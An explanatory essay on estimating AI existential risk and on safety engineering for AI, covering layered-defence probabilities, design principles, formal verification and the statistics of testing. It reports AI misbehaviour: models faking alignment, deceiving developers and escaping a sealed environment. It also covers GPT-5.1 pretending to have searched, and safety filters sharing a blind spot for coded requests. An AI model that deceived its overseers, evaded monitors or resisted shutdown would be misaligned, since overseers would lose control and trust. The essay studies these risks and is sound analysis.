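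Most realistic accounts combine the two forms. Each of Sotala's routes to disaster needs several things to happen, and there are several routes.

### Four chances to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, start from survival. They argue that humanity has four main ways to avoid destruction by AI, and that any one of them would be enough:

- **Technical plateau.** The science proves too difficult for anyone to build extremely powerful AI.
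- **Cultural plateau.** Humanity bans research that would lead to it.
- **Alignment.** Extremely powerful systems exist, but their goals keep them from destroying humanity.
- **Oversight.** Some systems do have destructive goals, but people reliably detect them and switch them off.

The authors compare these to slices of Swiss cheese, a common image in accident prevention, where a disaster happens only if the holes in every slice line up. They use "survive" to mean that people avoid extinction, a drastic fall in population and the loss of any meaningful choice about their lives over the next few thousand years. A world in which AI holds political power but leaves people a good deal of personal freedom would still count as survival.

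They calculate the probability of destruction by multiplying the chance that the first layer fails by the chance that the second fails *given that the first has failed*, and so on through the fourth. If each of these chances is 0.5, the result is about 6 percent. If each is 0.9, it is about 66 percent, and if each is 0.1, it is 1 in 10,000. Moderate disagreements about individual layers therefore become much larger disagreements about the total. They think nobody can justify the most optimistic figures, because each layer faces serious difficulties. They note that if the two plateaus together have at most an 80 percent chance of holding, alignment and oversight must together succeed at least 75 percent of the time to keep the risk under 5 percent.

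The words "given that" are easy to overlook, and they can make a large difference. Imagine that we don't know whether we live in an easy world, where each layer has a 10 percent chance of failing, or a hard one, where each has a 90 percent chance. The hard world might be one in which companies race one another and governments look away. If the two worlds are equally likely, each layer taken alone has a 50 percent chance of failing, exactly as in the first calculation. But the chance that all four fail is

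(0.5 × 0.9⁴) + (0.5 × 0.1⁴) ≈ 0.33.

The risk is 33 percent rather than 6 because the failure of one layer is evidence that we live in the hard world, where the next layer will probably fail too. If a single cause would defeat all four layers, the risk is 50 percent. So a shared cause reduces the risk when any one failure is fatal, but raises it when catastrophe requires every layer to fail.

Safety measures can also work against each other. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) gives the example of restricting powerful models to governments and trusted companies, which might prevent misuse but make it easier for a few people to seize power. Anyone who subtracts the probability of misuse from the total but leaves the probability of a power grab unchanged will overestimate the benefit of the restriction. Cappelen and colleagues see a similar conflict between preventing accidents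 and banning dangerous research, because an accident might persuade people to support a ban.

The 6 percent figure includes a 50 percent chance that the second layer, a ban, saves everyone, so anyone who uses it to argue that a ban is unnecessary is relying on the possibility of a ban. If people knew that there would be no ban, and the chances for the other three layers stayed the same, the risk would be 0.5³, or 12.5 percent.

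### Arguing from uncertainty

In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Scott Alexander (2023) gives the name "safe uncertainty fallacy" to the argument that AI will be fine because nobody can predict how it will turn out. He was criticizing the economist Tyler Cowen, who had written that nobody could foresee the effects of fire or the printing press either, and that people were right to go ahead with both.

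Alexander asks what we would think if astronomers saw a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. We would have no idea what was going to happen, but that would be no reason to relax, and we couldn't find the probability of catastrophe by counting possibilities. Suppose someone listed a hundred, such as that the aliens are scientists, missionaries or long dead, and put the danger at 1 percent because only one involved killing all humans. That would treat the possibilities as equally likely, which they need not be. The same person could also halve the estimate by inventing another hundred harmless possibilities, without learning anything about the aliens.

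The trick works just as well in reverse. Someone could list ninety-nine ways for AI to kill everyone and one way for things to go well, then announce a 99 percent chance of doom. Cowen worried about a milder version of this, in which people who argue about destruction for long enough talk themselves into pessimism because it is easier to describe than how a complicated world keeps working. That is a good reason to distrust dread that grows with the number of scenarios, but it isn't evidence that the risk is low.

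Past experience does not settle the probability of catastrophe, because people can disagree about which past events are relevant. Alexander notes that an optimist can point to about a hundred major inventions since the beginning of agriculture, none of which killed everyone. A pessimist can point to the dozen or so times that a more intelligent human species appeared and, by Alexander's account, the older species died out. The first comparison suggests a risk near zero and the second a risk near 100 percent, so choosing between them requires a separate argument.

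Alexander also says that someone who knows nothing about a statement should give it a probability of 50 percent. That rule has the same weakness as counting aliens. If at most one of three statements can be true and we know nothing about any of them, the rule gives them a total of 150 percent, so complete ignorance doesn't justify any particular probability, low or high.

### Severe harm, collapse and extinction

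Lists of AI disasters often mix very different outcomes. In the failure-mode analysis *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (October 2026), Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish three permanent ones: human extinction, the loss of what people need to rebuild a viable civilisation, and the loss of any real human influence over the future. They insist that evidence for one kind of harm does not by itself establish another. An AI-assisted attack might ruin the world economy without ending civilisation, and civilisation might collapse without everyone dying.

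Extinction is especially hard to establish. People live in widely separated places, some depend on modern infrastructure much less than others, and survivors may adapt. Anyone who predicts extinction has to explain what would kill the last survivors. Anyone who predicts permanent collapse has to explain why survivors could never rebuild, not just why rebuilding would take a long time. Permanent disempowerment might not require a disaster, since people could hand over decisions to AI one after another until they had no realistic way to take them back.

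Sienicki and Sienicki do not estimate the risk, but they separate it into two parts. The first is the probability of an AI-caused global catastrophe multiplied by the probability that such a catastrophe leads to one of the three permanent outcomes. If those probabilities were 20 percent and 10 percent, this part would be 2 percent. The second part covers permanent outcomes that happen without such a catastrophe. They also warn against multiplying the chances of avoiding each of the three outcomes as though they were independent. With a 90 percent chance of avoiding each, multiplication gives a 73 percent chance of avoiding all three, but the true figure could be anywhere from 70 to 90 percent.

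Some survivable failures may still add to the probability of catastrophe, though. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts a sudden takeover with an accumulative route, in which smaller, connected disruptions gradually push society past critical thresholds. Sotala likewise thought that a catastrophe that killed millions could weaken institutions and make a later AI failure worse. Twenty failure modes might not be survivable together, even if each would be survivable alone. Anyone who claims this still has to explain how the failures would combine, rather than just count them.

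### What the published estimates mean

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that he thought there was a greater than 10 percent chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* reports that this was his personal view, not Anthropic's, and that he said the risk from current models was low. Marcus Williams, a safety researcher at OpenAI, put the risk at 70 percent without regulation or a "coordinated slowdown", according to The Week. Hinton told the BBC that 10 percent within a decade did not seem unreasonable, but he also said in that interview that "Nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

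These figures and the earlier ones answer different questions:

| Who and when | What the estimate covers | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Adelstein, reviewing *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | Misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone | 2.6% |
| Carlsmith, April 2021 | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 | about 5% |
| Carlsmith, May 2022 | The same | above 10% |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | AI kills all humans within a decade | above 10% |
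| Alexander, 2023 | AI causes human extinction | 33% |
| Williams, September 2026 | AI kills all humans, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown | 70% |
| Soares, 2021 | Existential catastrophe by 2070 on three of Carlsmith's premises | 77% |

Hubinger's and Williams's figures differ by a factor of seven, but part of the gap may arise because Williams's is conditional on no slowdown. If Hubinger thought a slowdown fairly likely, the two could still agree about what would happen without one. The lowest figure in the table also covers only some routes to catastrophe. Matthew Adelstein, a blogger, put the chance that people would use AI to cause extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways at about 8 percent.

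None of these numbers is a measurement. An engineer can measure how often a valve fails by testing a thousand valves, and people can check a weather forecaster's 10 percent forecasts by counting how often it rained on those days. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objects that nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and that no field has a record of predicting one. He worries that the public will hear "10 percent" from the head of a research team and take it for an expert finding. Carlsmith himself called his estimate subjective and highly unstable.

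Gold is right about what the numbers are, but people who refuse to give one don't avoid the problem. Alexander complains that Cowen called extinction a "distant possibility" without saying whether he meant 1 percent or 30. Giving a number at least lets other people see where they disagree, if the author shows how they got it.

Adelstein estimated the probability of catastrophe by multiplying a 90 percent chance that people build superintelligent agents, a 30 percent chance that ordinary training fails to align them, a 30 percent chance that better methods fail too, a 40 percent chance that nobody shuts the technology down after a near miss, and an 80 percent chance that the AI can then kill or disempower everyone. The product is 2.6 percent. If ordinary training were certain to fail, with his other numbers unchanged, the total would be 8.6 percent. If instead it were certain that nobody would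 shut the technology down after a near miss, the total would be 6.5 percent. Adelstein's low estimate therefore depends partly on people being willing to halt.

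## Design principles that guard against failures nobody listed

Adelstein could give each stage of his estimate a probability because he had named the stages. Engineers also have to protect people from failures they cannot name. *Safe Design* (Hansson, 2006) explains the difference using decision theory's distinction between *risk* and *uncertainty*. A roulette player faces risk, because anyone can work out the odds. Under uncertainty, people don't know the odds and may not know all the possible outcomes. Designers always face some uncertainty, because a new type of failure can always occur.

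A design principle can protect people from an unforeseen failure by acting on something that many failures have in common. If a chemical plant stores one tonne of a toxic liquid instead of fifty, no leak can release more than one tonne, whether the cause is a corroded pipe, a forklift driver's mistake or something nobody has thought of. Engineers can set this limit without knowing how the liquid will escape, although they do have to know that it is toxic.

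### Four principles from engineering

Möller and Hansson (2008), in *Principles of engineering safety*, collected 24 principles from the literature and sorted them into four categories: inherently safe design, safety reserves, safe fail and procedural safeguards. Varshney (2016), in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, looked for an AI counterpart to each category.

Inherently safe design means removing a hazard rather than controlling it. A chemical engineer might choose a reaction that runs at low temperature and pressure instead of containing a violent one in a strong vessel. How the vessel might fail then matters much less. But this doesn't protect against a hazard that nobody has recognised, such as a replacement chemical that turns out to cause cancer.

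Varshney worries that complex AI models pick up quirks in their training data. Suppose a program learns to detect pneumonia from a label that one hospital prints on the X-rays of its sickest patients. It will score well there and fail elsewhere. Varshney recommends using models that people can understand and leaving out any information that has no causal connection with the outcome. *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (2016) argues that explaining a complex model afterwards is not enough, because the explanation is not the rule the model uses. Large language models, with their billions of weights, are nowhere near this standard. Even for self-driving cars, *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) describes the field as "far from reaching" inherently safe AI.

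Safety reserves are extra strength. A bridge with a safety factor of 2 can hold twice the greatest load engineers expect. Hansson lists five things this protects against: heavier loads than expected, weaker materials, imperfect theory, unknown ways of failing, and human error. Engineers can estimate the first two from data, at least roughly. They can't calculate the others, because no calculation can correct for the chance that it is wrong. If a bridge has to carry 500 tonnes and can hold 1,000, it could still carry a full load after some undiscovered form of decay destroyed 40 percent of its strength, but not after the decay destroyed 60 percent.

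The nearest AI counterpart is to choose the model whose worst result is least bad. In Varshney's notation, θ stands for the unknown conditions, R(*h*, θ) for the expected error of model *h* under them, and R\*(θ) for the error of the best possible model. The developer picks the *h* that minimizes the largest value of R(*h*, θ) − R\*(θ).

Suppose model A misreads 2 percent of X-rays at the hospital where its developers trained it and 20 percent elsewhere, while model B misreads 4 and 6 percent. If the best possible models would misread 2 and 5 percent, A falls short by up to 15 percentage points and B by at most 2. The developer should choose B because its largest shortfall is smaller, even though A is better at the first hospital. This method doesn't require knowing where doctors will use the model, but it covers only the range of conditions that somebody thought to include.

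A reserve of strength also requires a measurable load. Engineers measure a bridge's load in tonnes, but there is no unit for the ingenuity a computer barrier can withstand, so nobody can build one to twice the necessary strength.

Safe fail means that a system remains safe when it stops working properly. For example, a chemical plant might have a valve that a spring closes whenever the power fails, whatever the cause, to cut off the supply of chemicals. Notes on system safety from MIT OpenCourseWare call this a passive safeguard because it relies on physical principles. Active safeguards are less reliable because they must first detect the danger, but passive safeguards restrict the design more and are not always feasible.

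Machine-learning researchers have an active version called the reject option, in which a model that is unsure declines to answer and refers the case to a person. But a model's confidence means little when a case is unlike anything in its training data, and unforeseen failures are especially likely in such cases. Varshney therefore recommends sending every case with a rare combination of features to a person, however confident the model is.

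Procedural safeguards include training, warnings and audits. A plant worker who reports a strange smell may catch a leak that no sensor could detect. For AI, Varshney's equivalents are software that guides inexperienced users, and open code and data that outsiders can inspect. But people can also respond to safety measures in unexpected ways. Hansson notes that drivers with better brakes have driven faster or braked later.

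### Limiting what a system can do

Other principles restrict an AI system's powers without changing the model. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) takes several from industries where accidents can kill. Under the principle of least privilege, an agent (a system that takes actions by itself) gets only the permissions it needs for its task. Separation of duties prevents any single agent from controlling or misusing the whole system. Loose coupling limits how tightly a system's parts depend on one another, so one failure is less likely to set off a rapid series of others.

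If an agent that books business trips has a payment card with a $2,000 limit, it cannot spend more than that on the card. The limit holds whether the agent tries to overspend because of a bug, a malicious email that hijacks it, or some odd goal it acquired in training. Default deny works the same way, with the owner allowing the agent to search for flights and buy tickets and blocking everything else.

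These limits become harder to set as a system becomes more general, because permissions that are harmless alone can be dangerous together. An agent that can read a customer database and send email can leak the database, and its job may require both permissions. The owner could let it email only approved addresses, but a general assistant with hundreds of permissions has far more combinations than anyone can check.

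Hendrycks and Mazeika also argue that safety is "far from just a matter of directly addressing failure modes". Commercial pressure, a shortage of safety staff, and operators who have learned to ignore constant alarms make many kinds of failure more likely. A company that reduces false alarms may therefore prevent an accident nobody predicted.

Adding safeguards can make a system worse if people no longer understand how it works. In *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, Coral imagines an amateur who invents twenty codes and applies them one after another, assuming nobody could break them all. She says an intern at the National Security Agency would break the whole thing in an afternoon. She wants the main defence to have a simple explanation of why it is secure, as the password hash does, and accepts backups only if they don't make the system harder to understand.

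### A system that suspends itself

Yudkowsky's proposal to suspend a self-improving AI after a set amount of improvement means its programmers don't have to guess how fast it will improve. Suppose they go home for eight hours. If the system becomes 1 percent more capable every hour, it will be about 8 percent more capable when they return, but if its capability doubles every hour, it will be 256 times as capable. A plan to check on it in the morning is safe in the first case and possibly disastrous in the second, so the plan depends on the guess about speed.

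Now suppose the system measures its own improvement and suspends itself once it has gained 10 percent since a programmer last approved it. At the slower rate it runs all night, and at the faster rate it stops after about eight minutes. If it could gain 10 percent in a millisecond, it would stop then. The speed of improvement still determines when the programmers have to come back to work, but it no longer affects how capable the system is when they arrive.

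The programmers also have to check for gains in capability before a new version starts running. If a single change made the system fifty times as capable, measuring the gain afterward would be too late. Yudkowsky therefore wanted a system that discovered new abilities to wait for an operator's approval before using them. Requiring approval, rather than only allowing a veto, keeps the system from using them while the operator is asleep.

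The design still assumes that the measurement detects the abilities that matter and that the suspension works even if the system would do better at its task by avoiding it. Somebody also has to decide that a 10 percent gain is safe. Small gains compound, so a programmer who approves 25 of them in a row ends up with a system more than ten times as capable as the original. Yudkowsky accepts that such a system might fail because of some other mistake, but he prefers that to a system that causes harm even when it works as intended.

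Relying on assumptions about a measurement and an off switch is still better than guessing how fast a system will improve, because engineers can examine those assumptions in advance. The most doubtful assumption is that a very capable system would not interfere with the measurement or the switch.

### When layers fail together

Engineers often use several safeguards because any one of them may have an unknown weakness. Sweden plans to bury its nuclear waste deep in rock, in copper canisters surrounded by clay. Hansson notes that, by the usual calculations, not all of these barriers are needed. They are included because a canister might fail in a way the calculations left out.

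Hansson makes the same point with an imaginary ship that experts have calculated to be practically unsinkable. He thinks a good engineer would keep the lifeboats, even though an economist might conclude that they cost too much for the few lives they would save. Suppose the calculated chance of sinking is one in a million per voyage, but there is a 1 percent chance that the calculation is wrong and the true figure is one in a thousand. The overall chance is then about 11 in a million, and nearly all of it comes from the possible mistake.

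As with the seven keys to the password file, extra layers help only to the extent that they fail independently. Imagine an AI company with three safeguards against dangerous requests: a filter on what users ask, a monitor that watches the model work, and a filter on its answers. Each one misses 10 percent of dangerous requests. If the misses are independent, all three fail together in

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

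of cases, or 0.1 percent. Now suppose that all three rely on the same language model, which cannot recognise danger in 2 percent of requests because they use an unfamiliar code. In the other 98 percent, the misses are independent as before. The total is

0.02 + (0.98 × 0.001) ≈ 0.021,

or 2.1 percent, about 21 times as high. A fourth safeguard with the same blind spot would bring the total down only to 2.01 percent, and no number of such safeguards could bring it below 2 percent. Halving the blind spot would bring the original total down to 1.1 percent.

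In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) examined whether real alignment techniques share weaknesses in this way by comparing seven techniques against seven conditions that might defeat them. Three are fairly cheap and fit easily into how companies already train models. In the first, people rate a model's answers and training favours the highly rated ones. In the second, another AI supplies the ratings, guided by written principles. In the third, a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model.

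Dung and Mai judged that five conditions could defeat all three:

- AI becomes extremely capable, or its abilities jump suddenly.
- Models learn early in training to pretend that they share their developers' goals.
- Training on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave much more widely.
- Checking an answer is not much easier than producing it.
- A model that behaves well in training behaves dangerously in new situations.

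Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and it rests more on argument than experiment. Still, it suggests that a company using all three techniques has much less protection than one might expect from three. A more promising pair is debate, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge, and changes to a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty. In Dung and Mai's table, the only weakness these two clearly share is dangerous behaviour in new situations. Nobody has yet shown that debate works in a highly capable general system.

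The comparison leaves out monitoring and other controls that act on a system from outside. A spending limit does not depend on how a model's training carries over to new situations, so it could still work when all three techniques fail.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade. Better theory has since cut the failure rate to less than 0.4 percent per decade. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, cite these figures in arguing that AI also needs safety guarantees with numbers attached, which tests alone cannot provide. Their proposal has three parts:

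- A **world model** describes mathematically how an AI system's outputs would affect the world, and how uncertain those predictions are.
- A **safety specification** states mathematically which effects are acceptable.
- A **verifier** produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or an upper limit on the probability that it does not.

One of their examples is translating software from one programming language to another. The specification requires the new program to behave like the old one and to be free of certain kinds of security flaw. The world model describes the inputs the program may receive and what an attacker can do. A language model writes the translation, and the verifier checks it. Nobody has to understand or trust the language model, because a translation that fails the check is never used. The check covers every input the world model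 allows, including ones no tester would have tried.

Each part can be wrong. Suppose someone proves a plan safe using a world model that has at most a 0.1 percent chance of error at each step. Over 1,000 steps, the proof guarantees only that the probability of safety is at least 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. A world model can also leave out something important. Hackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware that the proofs did not cover.

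Dalrymple and colleagues answer that an AI that is dangerous because it can reliably carry out complicated plans would need to make accurate predictions, so accurate world models must be possible. But such models may not be enough for verification. The AI has to predict only the effects that matter for its plan's success, whereas a verifier has to rule out every unacceptable effect. The AI's predictions might also be in a form that people cannot read.

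It is fairly easy to specify that a car must not hit anything, but very hard to define harm for a chatbot that gives advice about anything. Developers can use a substitute goal that is easier to measure, but a system that pursues it strongly enough may meet it without achieving what they wanted. For example, a hospital system told to minimise deaths on the wards could send dying patients home.

A specification can also reintroduce the need to list failures in advance. One early application the paper suggests is a machine for making DNA that provably cannot produce certain pathogens. If the specification is a list of known pathogens, the proof covers only the pathogens on that list.

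The verifier is the easiest part to trust when it produces a formal proof, because checking a proof is much simpler than finding one and can take only a few hundred lines of code. But developers cannot yet produce such proofs for most large systems, and weaker methods that sample a system's behaviour may miss rare failures. The proof must also apply to the system people actually use.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work on this approach since 2024, and the results so far concern software much more than powerful AI. According to ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), in November 2025 the programme dropped its plan to pay for specialised AI development because ordinary frontier models had improved faster than expected and seemed likely to acquire the necessary skills anyway. It put more money into tools for proofs instead, and then made cybersecurity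 its first application area.

The original plan was also to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through verified "gatekeepers". By May 2026, in *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann, who directs the programme, considered timely international agreement less likely. Her best evidence that verification works comes from an earlier American military programme, in which verified software withstood testers' sustained attacks on real systems, including a helicopter with people on board. The effort such proofs require has grown steeply with the size of the system, and she hopes AI can reduce it. She expects trust to rest increasingly on the proofs' specifications and assumptions, which people will still have to inspect carefully.

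World models remain the least developed part. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) envisions a next generation of agents whose world models are both learned and open to formal analysis, though researchers can already measure some of the errors in simpler world models. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works, warns that accurate predictions do not make a system safe. A mistake in what the system observes, remembers or predicts can lead to a dangerous decision, and can persist when the system updates itself.

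### Whether the principles can apply to trained networks

Supporters of a halt can accept all these principles and still object that nobody knows how to build them into the goals a network acquires in training. A programmer can write down Yudkowsky's rule that an AI should never search for ways to do harm, but nobody can read a network's weights to confirm that it learned the rule.

*AGI Ruin* (2022) explains why more training might not help. Developers cannot let a dangerously capable system try to kill people and then correct it, so they have to train it under safe conditions and hope its good behaviour persists under dangerous ones. But a more capable system has options a weaker one lacked. It might, for example, be able to deceive its developers for the first time, so a problem that was absent throughout training could appear when it is too late to correct it. Dung and Mai's table lends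 this some support, because they judged that unsafe behaviour in new situations could defeat six of the seven techniques.

The best answer is that many of the principles do not have to be part of a network's goals. The travel agent cannot exceed its card's limit, whatever its goals are, and the verifier in the translation example rejects a bad program regardless of why the network wrote it. Dalrymple and colleagues likewise do not specify how developers should build the AI at the centre of their scheme, and they allow it to remain impossible to interpret.

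This answer is strong for a system with few ways to affect the world, but weaker for one much cleverer than the people who set its limits. Barriers are usually software with flaws of their own, and in July 2026 OpenAI's agents got out of a supposedly sealed environment without being superintelligent. Yudkowsky also thinks a mind far above human level could probably escape by manipulating people through any output they read. Nobody can test that claim directly, but a spending limit would not stop a system that could persuade its owner to raise the limit.

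### Building less general systems

Another answer is to avoid building systems that are so hard to control. Governments can keep roads safe by setting a speed limit, without having to make the fastest possible car safe at top speed. For machine learning in vehicles and other autonomous systems, *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (2021) recommends restricting what the learned parts do, and notes that industrial standards also limit the conditions in which they operate. For instance, a driverless car might run only on certain streets in good weather, with a simpler backup system to stop it if those conditions change.

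Yudkowsky objects that abilities spread beyond the task developers intended. Nobody can build a system that drives red cars but not blue ones, because the same skill works for both. This is a good reason to doubt that training a general agent only on harmless tasks will make it harmless, but it is less persuasive against narrow systems. He cites AlphaZero, which surpassed all human knowledge of Go after about a day of self-play, as a warning that AI will not stop at the human level. But it played only board games, so it is also evidence that a system can far exceed people at one thing without being able to do much else.

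A more ambitious proposal is Scientist AI, from Yoshua Bengio and colleagues. It would explain observations and answer questions, stating how uncertain it was, but would not pursue goals in the world. Dung and Mai judged that this would avoid several weaknesses of current techniques, including early deception, which probably requires goals. They were less sure it would stay safe if it became highly capable. Goals might emerge anyway, and people could misuse its answers or let it persuade them to give it more access.

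They also expect such systems to be less capable than conventional ones for the foreseeable future. Companies would then have to give up performance for safety, a sacrifice that researchers call a safety tax, while their competitors might refuse to do the same. Dung and Mai suggest that publicly funded projects could develop Scientist AI because they face less commercial pressure.

Yudkowsky's harshest objection is that a sponge is perfectly safe, but making one does not stop another laboratory from destroying the world six months later. This is a serious problem for anyone who expects less general systems to remove the danger by themselves, but it does not show that those systems are unsafe. A halt has the same problem if some developers ignore it.

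### Which version of step 3 survives

According to Step 3, no available method except listing every possible failure makes AI safe enough. That is not true of all AI. For example, a hospital can limit its X-ray program to one task and send unusual cases to a doctor without knowing every way the program might fail.

How hard today's frontier systems are to make safe depends largely on what developers allow them to do. A model that drafts code for a verifier to check is much easier to make safe than the same model running overnight with internet access and permission to execute whatever it writes. Least privilege and independent safeguards could reduce the danger considerably, but they don't help if a company gives its agents wide access because customers want it. In that case, developers are not using an available method, which is a reason to require it before concluding that the work must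 stop.

Step 3 still holds for general agents that far exceed human ability and have many ways to act in the world. Nobody can reliably give such a system the goals its makers intend, write a complete specification of harm for it, or show that outside limits would hold against it. Developers could withhold those powers, but Yudkowsky's argument about manipulation implies that at some level of ability even answering questions becomes a power, and developers can't find that level from any design principle.

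## Tests and how much a passed test shows

Developers have to test a system to find out how dangerous its abilities are. In a test, they observe the system under conditions they choose. They don't choose what the system does, so they may see a failure that nobody had thought to list.

OpenAI released GPT-5.1 with a misbehaviour that the company was not tracking. The model sometimes opened a web browser, used it as a calculator, and behaved as though it had searched for something. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) call this "calculator hacking" in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They later had GPT-5.1 respond to a large sample of real conversations, and an automated auditor found the behaviour while checking the responses for new kinds of misbehaviour. They concluded that the same audit would have caught it before the release.

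One failure proves that a system can fail in that way. How much a passed test shows depends on how many trials it included and how closely they resembled real use.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails in a fraction *p* of trials. If the trials are independent, the chance that it passes *n* of them in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers who have seen *n* passes and no failures can ask how high *p* could be before such a clean record became implausible. By the usual standard, that happens when the chance of the record falls to 5 percent:

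(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is very close to −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost equal to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

By the rule of three, if a system has no failures in n trials, testers can say with 95 percent confidence that its failure rate is below about 3/n. After 300 trials without a failure, that limit is 1 percent. To support a rate below one in a million, testers need about three million trials without a failure. If one of those three million trials fails, the limit rises to about 1.6 in a million, and testers need roughly 1.7 million more trials without a failure to bring it back to one in a million.

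Whether a failure rate of one in a million is good enough depends on how often people use the system and how much harm a failure does. At that rate, a chatbot that answers a billion messages a day would fail a thousand times a day, which may be tolerable if a failure means a rude reply. If a single failure would be a catastrophe, the system has a 63 percent chance of causing one in its first million uses. To bring the upper limit on that chance down to 1 percent, testers would need about 300 million trials without a failure, or 300 for every use. Applying the same limit to the chatbot would take 300 billion such trials for each day of service.

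### Software that must almost never fail

Testing can take too long to show that a system is reliable enough, a problem aircraft engineers faced long before AI developers did. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a system that may have no more than a one in a billion chance of failing during a 10-hour mission. Such a system would average 10 billion hours between failures, so engineers testing one copy would expect to wait more than a million years for the first. With 10,000 copies running at once, the expected wait would still be 114 years, and engineers could not estimate the true failure rate well from a single failure.

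Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also asked whether engineers could reach the required reliability faster by repairing each bug as they found it. They used data from an earlier experiment with six programs. One program failed on 98 percent of inputs after the first repair, but on less than 0.1 percent after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would be reliable enough after 23 repairs.

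But each repair leaves rarer bugs, which take longer to find. At ten inputs a second, the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years to appear. For the other five programs, the last bug that needed fixing would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. Ranum complained that "penetrate and patch" had failed for one web browser. These figures show that even when the method works, it becomes impractically slow well before a program is safe enough to fly an aeroplane.

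Systems that make few decisions are an exception. If a program receives one input a month and engineers can test an input in a tenth of a second, they could expect to test enough inputs in 16 days. Butler and Finelli thought this would seldom help with the systems they cared about, because a flight-control computer takes ten or more inputs a second. Testers also have to check each answer, which often takes longer than producing it.

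Other specialists reached similar conclusions. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, found that people can scientifically justify only fairly modest levels of reliability. The international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing for its most demanding class of software. But *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that the same standard warns that engineers will find it very difficult to demonstrate extremely high reliability this way.

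Airlines fly with such software anyway, so the case for trusting it must rest on more than tests. Someone who argues for halting AI because no feasible amount of testing could prove it safe has to explain why other evidence is enough for aircraft but not for AI. There may be a good reason, since aircraft engineers write a specification and can inspect the program, while developers of large language models can do neither very well.

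### Estimating failures nobody has seen

The rule of three applies to a failure that testers have defined and are looking for. They would also like to know how many kinds of failure are missing from their list. Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good developed a way to estimate something close to this while working on Enigma at Bletchley Park.

The method is to count the kinds of failure that have appeared exactly once and divide by the number of trials. If 10,000 trials include 12 such kinds, the chance that the next trial will show a new kind is about

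12 / 10,000 = 0.12 percent.

To see why, suppose the testers set aside one of the 10,000 trials at random. The other 9,999 would have prepared them for it unless it was the only trial to show its kind of failure, which is true of 12 of the 10,000. The next trial is in almost the same position as the one set aside.

Two systems that fail equally often can therefore differ greatly in how likely they are to fail in ways testers haven't seen. If one fails 600 times in 10,000 trials but always in the same three ways, the Good–Turing estimate is zero. Other kinds of failure may still exist, but they are probably uncommon. If the other also fails 600 times, but 120 of those failures are of kinds seen only once, the estimate is 1.2 percent, and its developers should expect many more new kinds of failure.

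People who accept that no list of failures is complete can use the method to estimate how incomplete theirs is. At 0.12 percent, a million messages would include about 1,200 with a kind of failure the testers had never seen. But the estimate does not measure how serious those failures would be. It also depends on how testers sort failures into kinds. If they split one common kind into many narrow ones, more kinds will appear only once, and the estimate will rise even though the system has not changed.

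### When the next trial is different

Both methods assume that trials are independent and that the next one takes place under the same conditions as the earlier ones. A thousand nearly identical questions provide little more evidence than one, because a system that answers the first correctly will probably answer the rest correctly too. A change in conditions can cause a much larger error in the calculation.

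Suppose a system never fails on ordinary messages but fails half the time on a rare kind that makes up one in ten million test messages. Its overall failure rate is one in 20 million. It would have about an 86 percent chance of completing three million trials without a failure, and the testers would correctly conclude that it fails less than once in a million messages drawn from that mix. If a news event or a new product then makes the rare kind a thousand times more common, the failure rate rises to one in 20,000. An attacker who discovers the rare kind and sends nothing else can make the system fail half the time.

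In every case, the testers would have calculated the failure rate correctly, but only for the mixture of messages they tested. An attacker, or a goal-directed AI that searches for weak points, can choose a different mixture. So a developer who sees 12 unfamiliar failures in 10,000 ordinary trials learns almost nothing about how many failures a determined attacker could find.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from small samples

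Since nobody can run billions of trials before every release, researchers have looked for ways to learn about rare behaviour from much smaller samples. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts from the fact that a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time. A prompt that usually produces a refusal might produce a harmful answer once in a thousand attempts. Each prompt therefore has its own probability of producing a harmful answer, even if it hasn't produced one so far.

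Jones and colleagues estimated these probabilities for a few hundred prompts and took the ten highest. After a mathematical transformation, such points tend to fall near a straight line, which they extended to predict the risk from the most dangerous prompt in a much larger set. When they used 900 prompts to predict the worst of 90,000, 86 percent of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk. In similar tests, the method underestimated the risk 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method.

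The largest sets in these experiments were about a thousand times the size of the samples, while companies handle billions of messages a day. Jones and colleagues also didn't study what happens when users' requests change or attackers adapt to the model.

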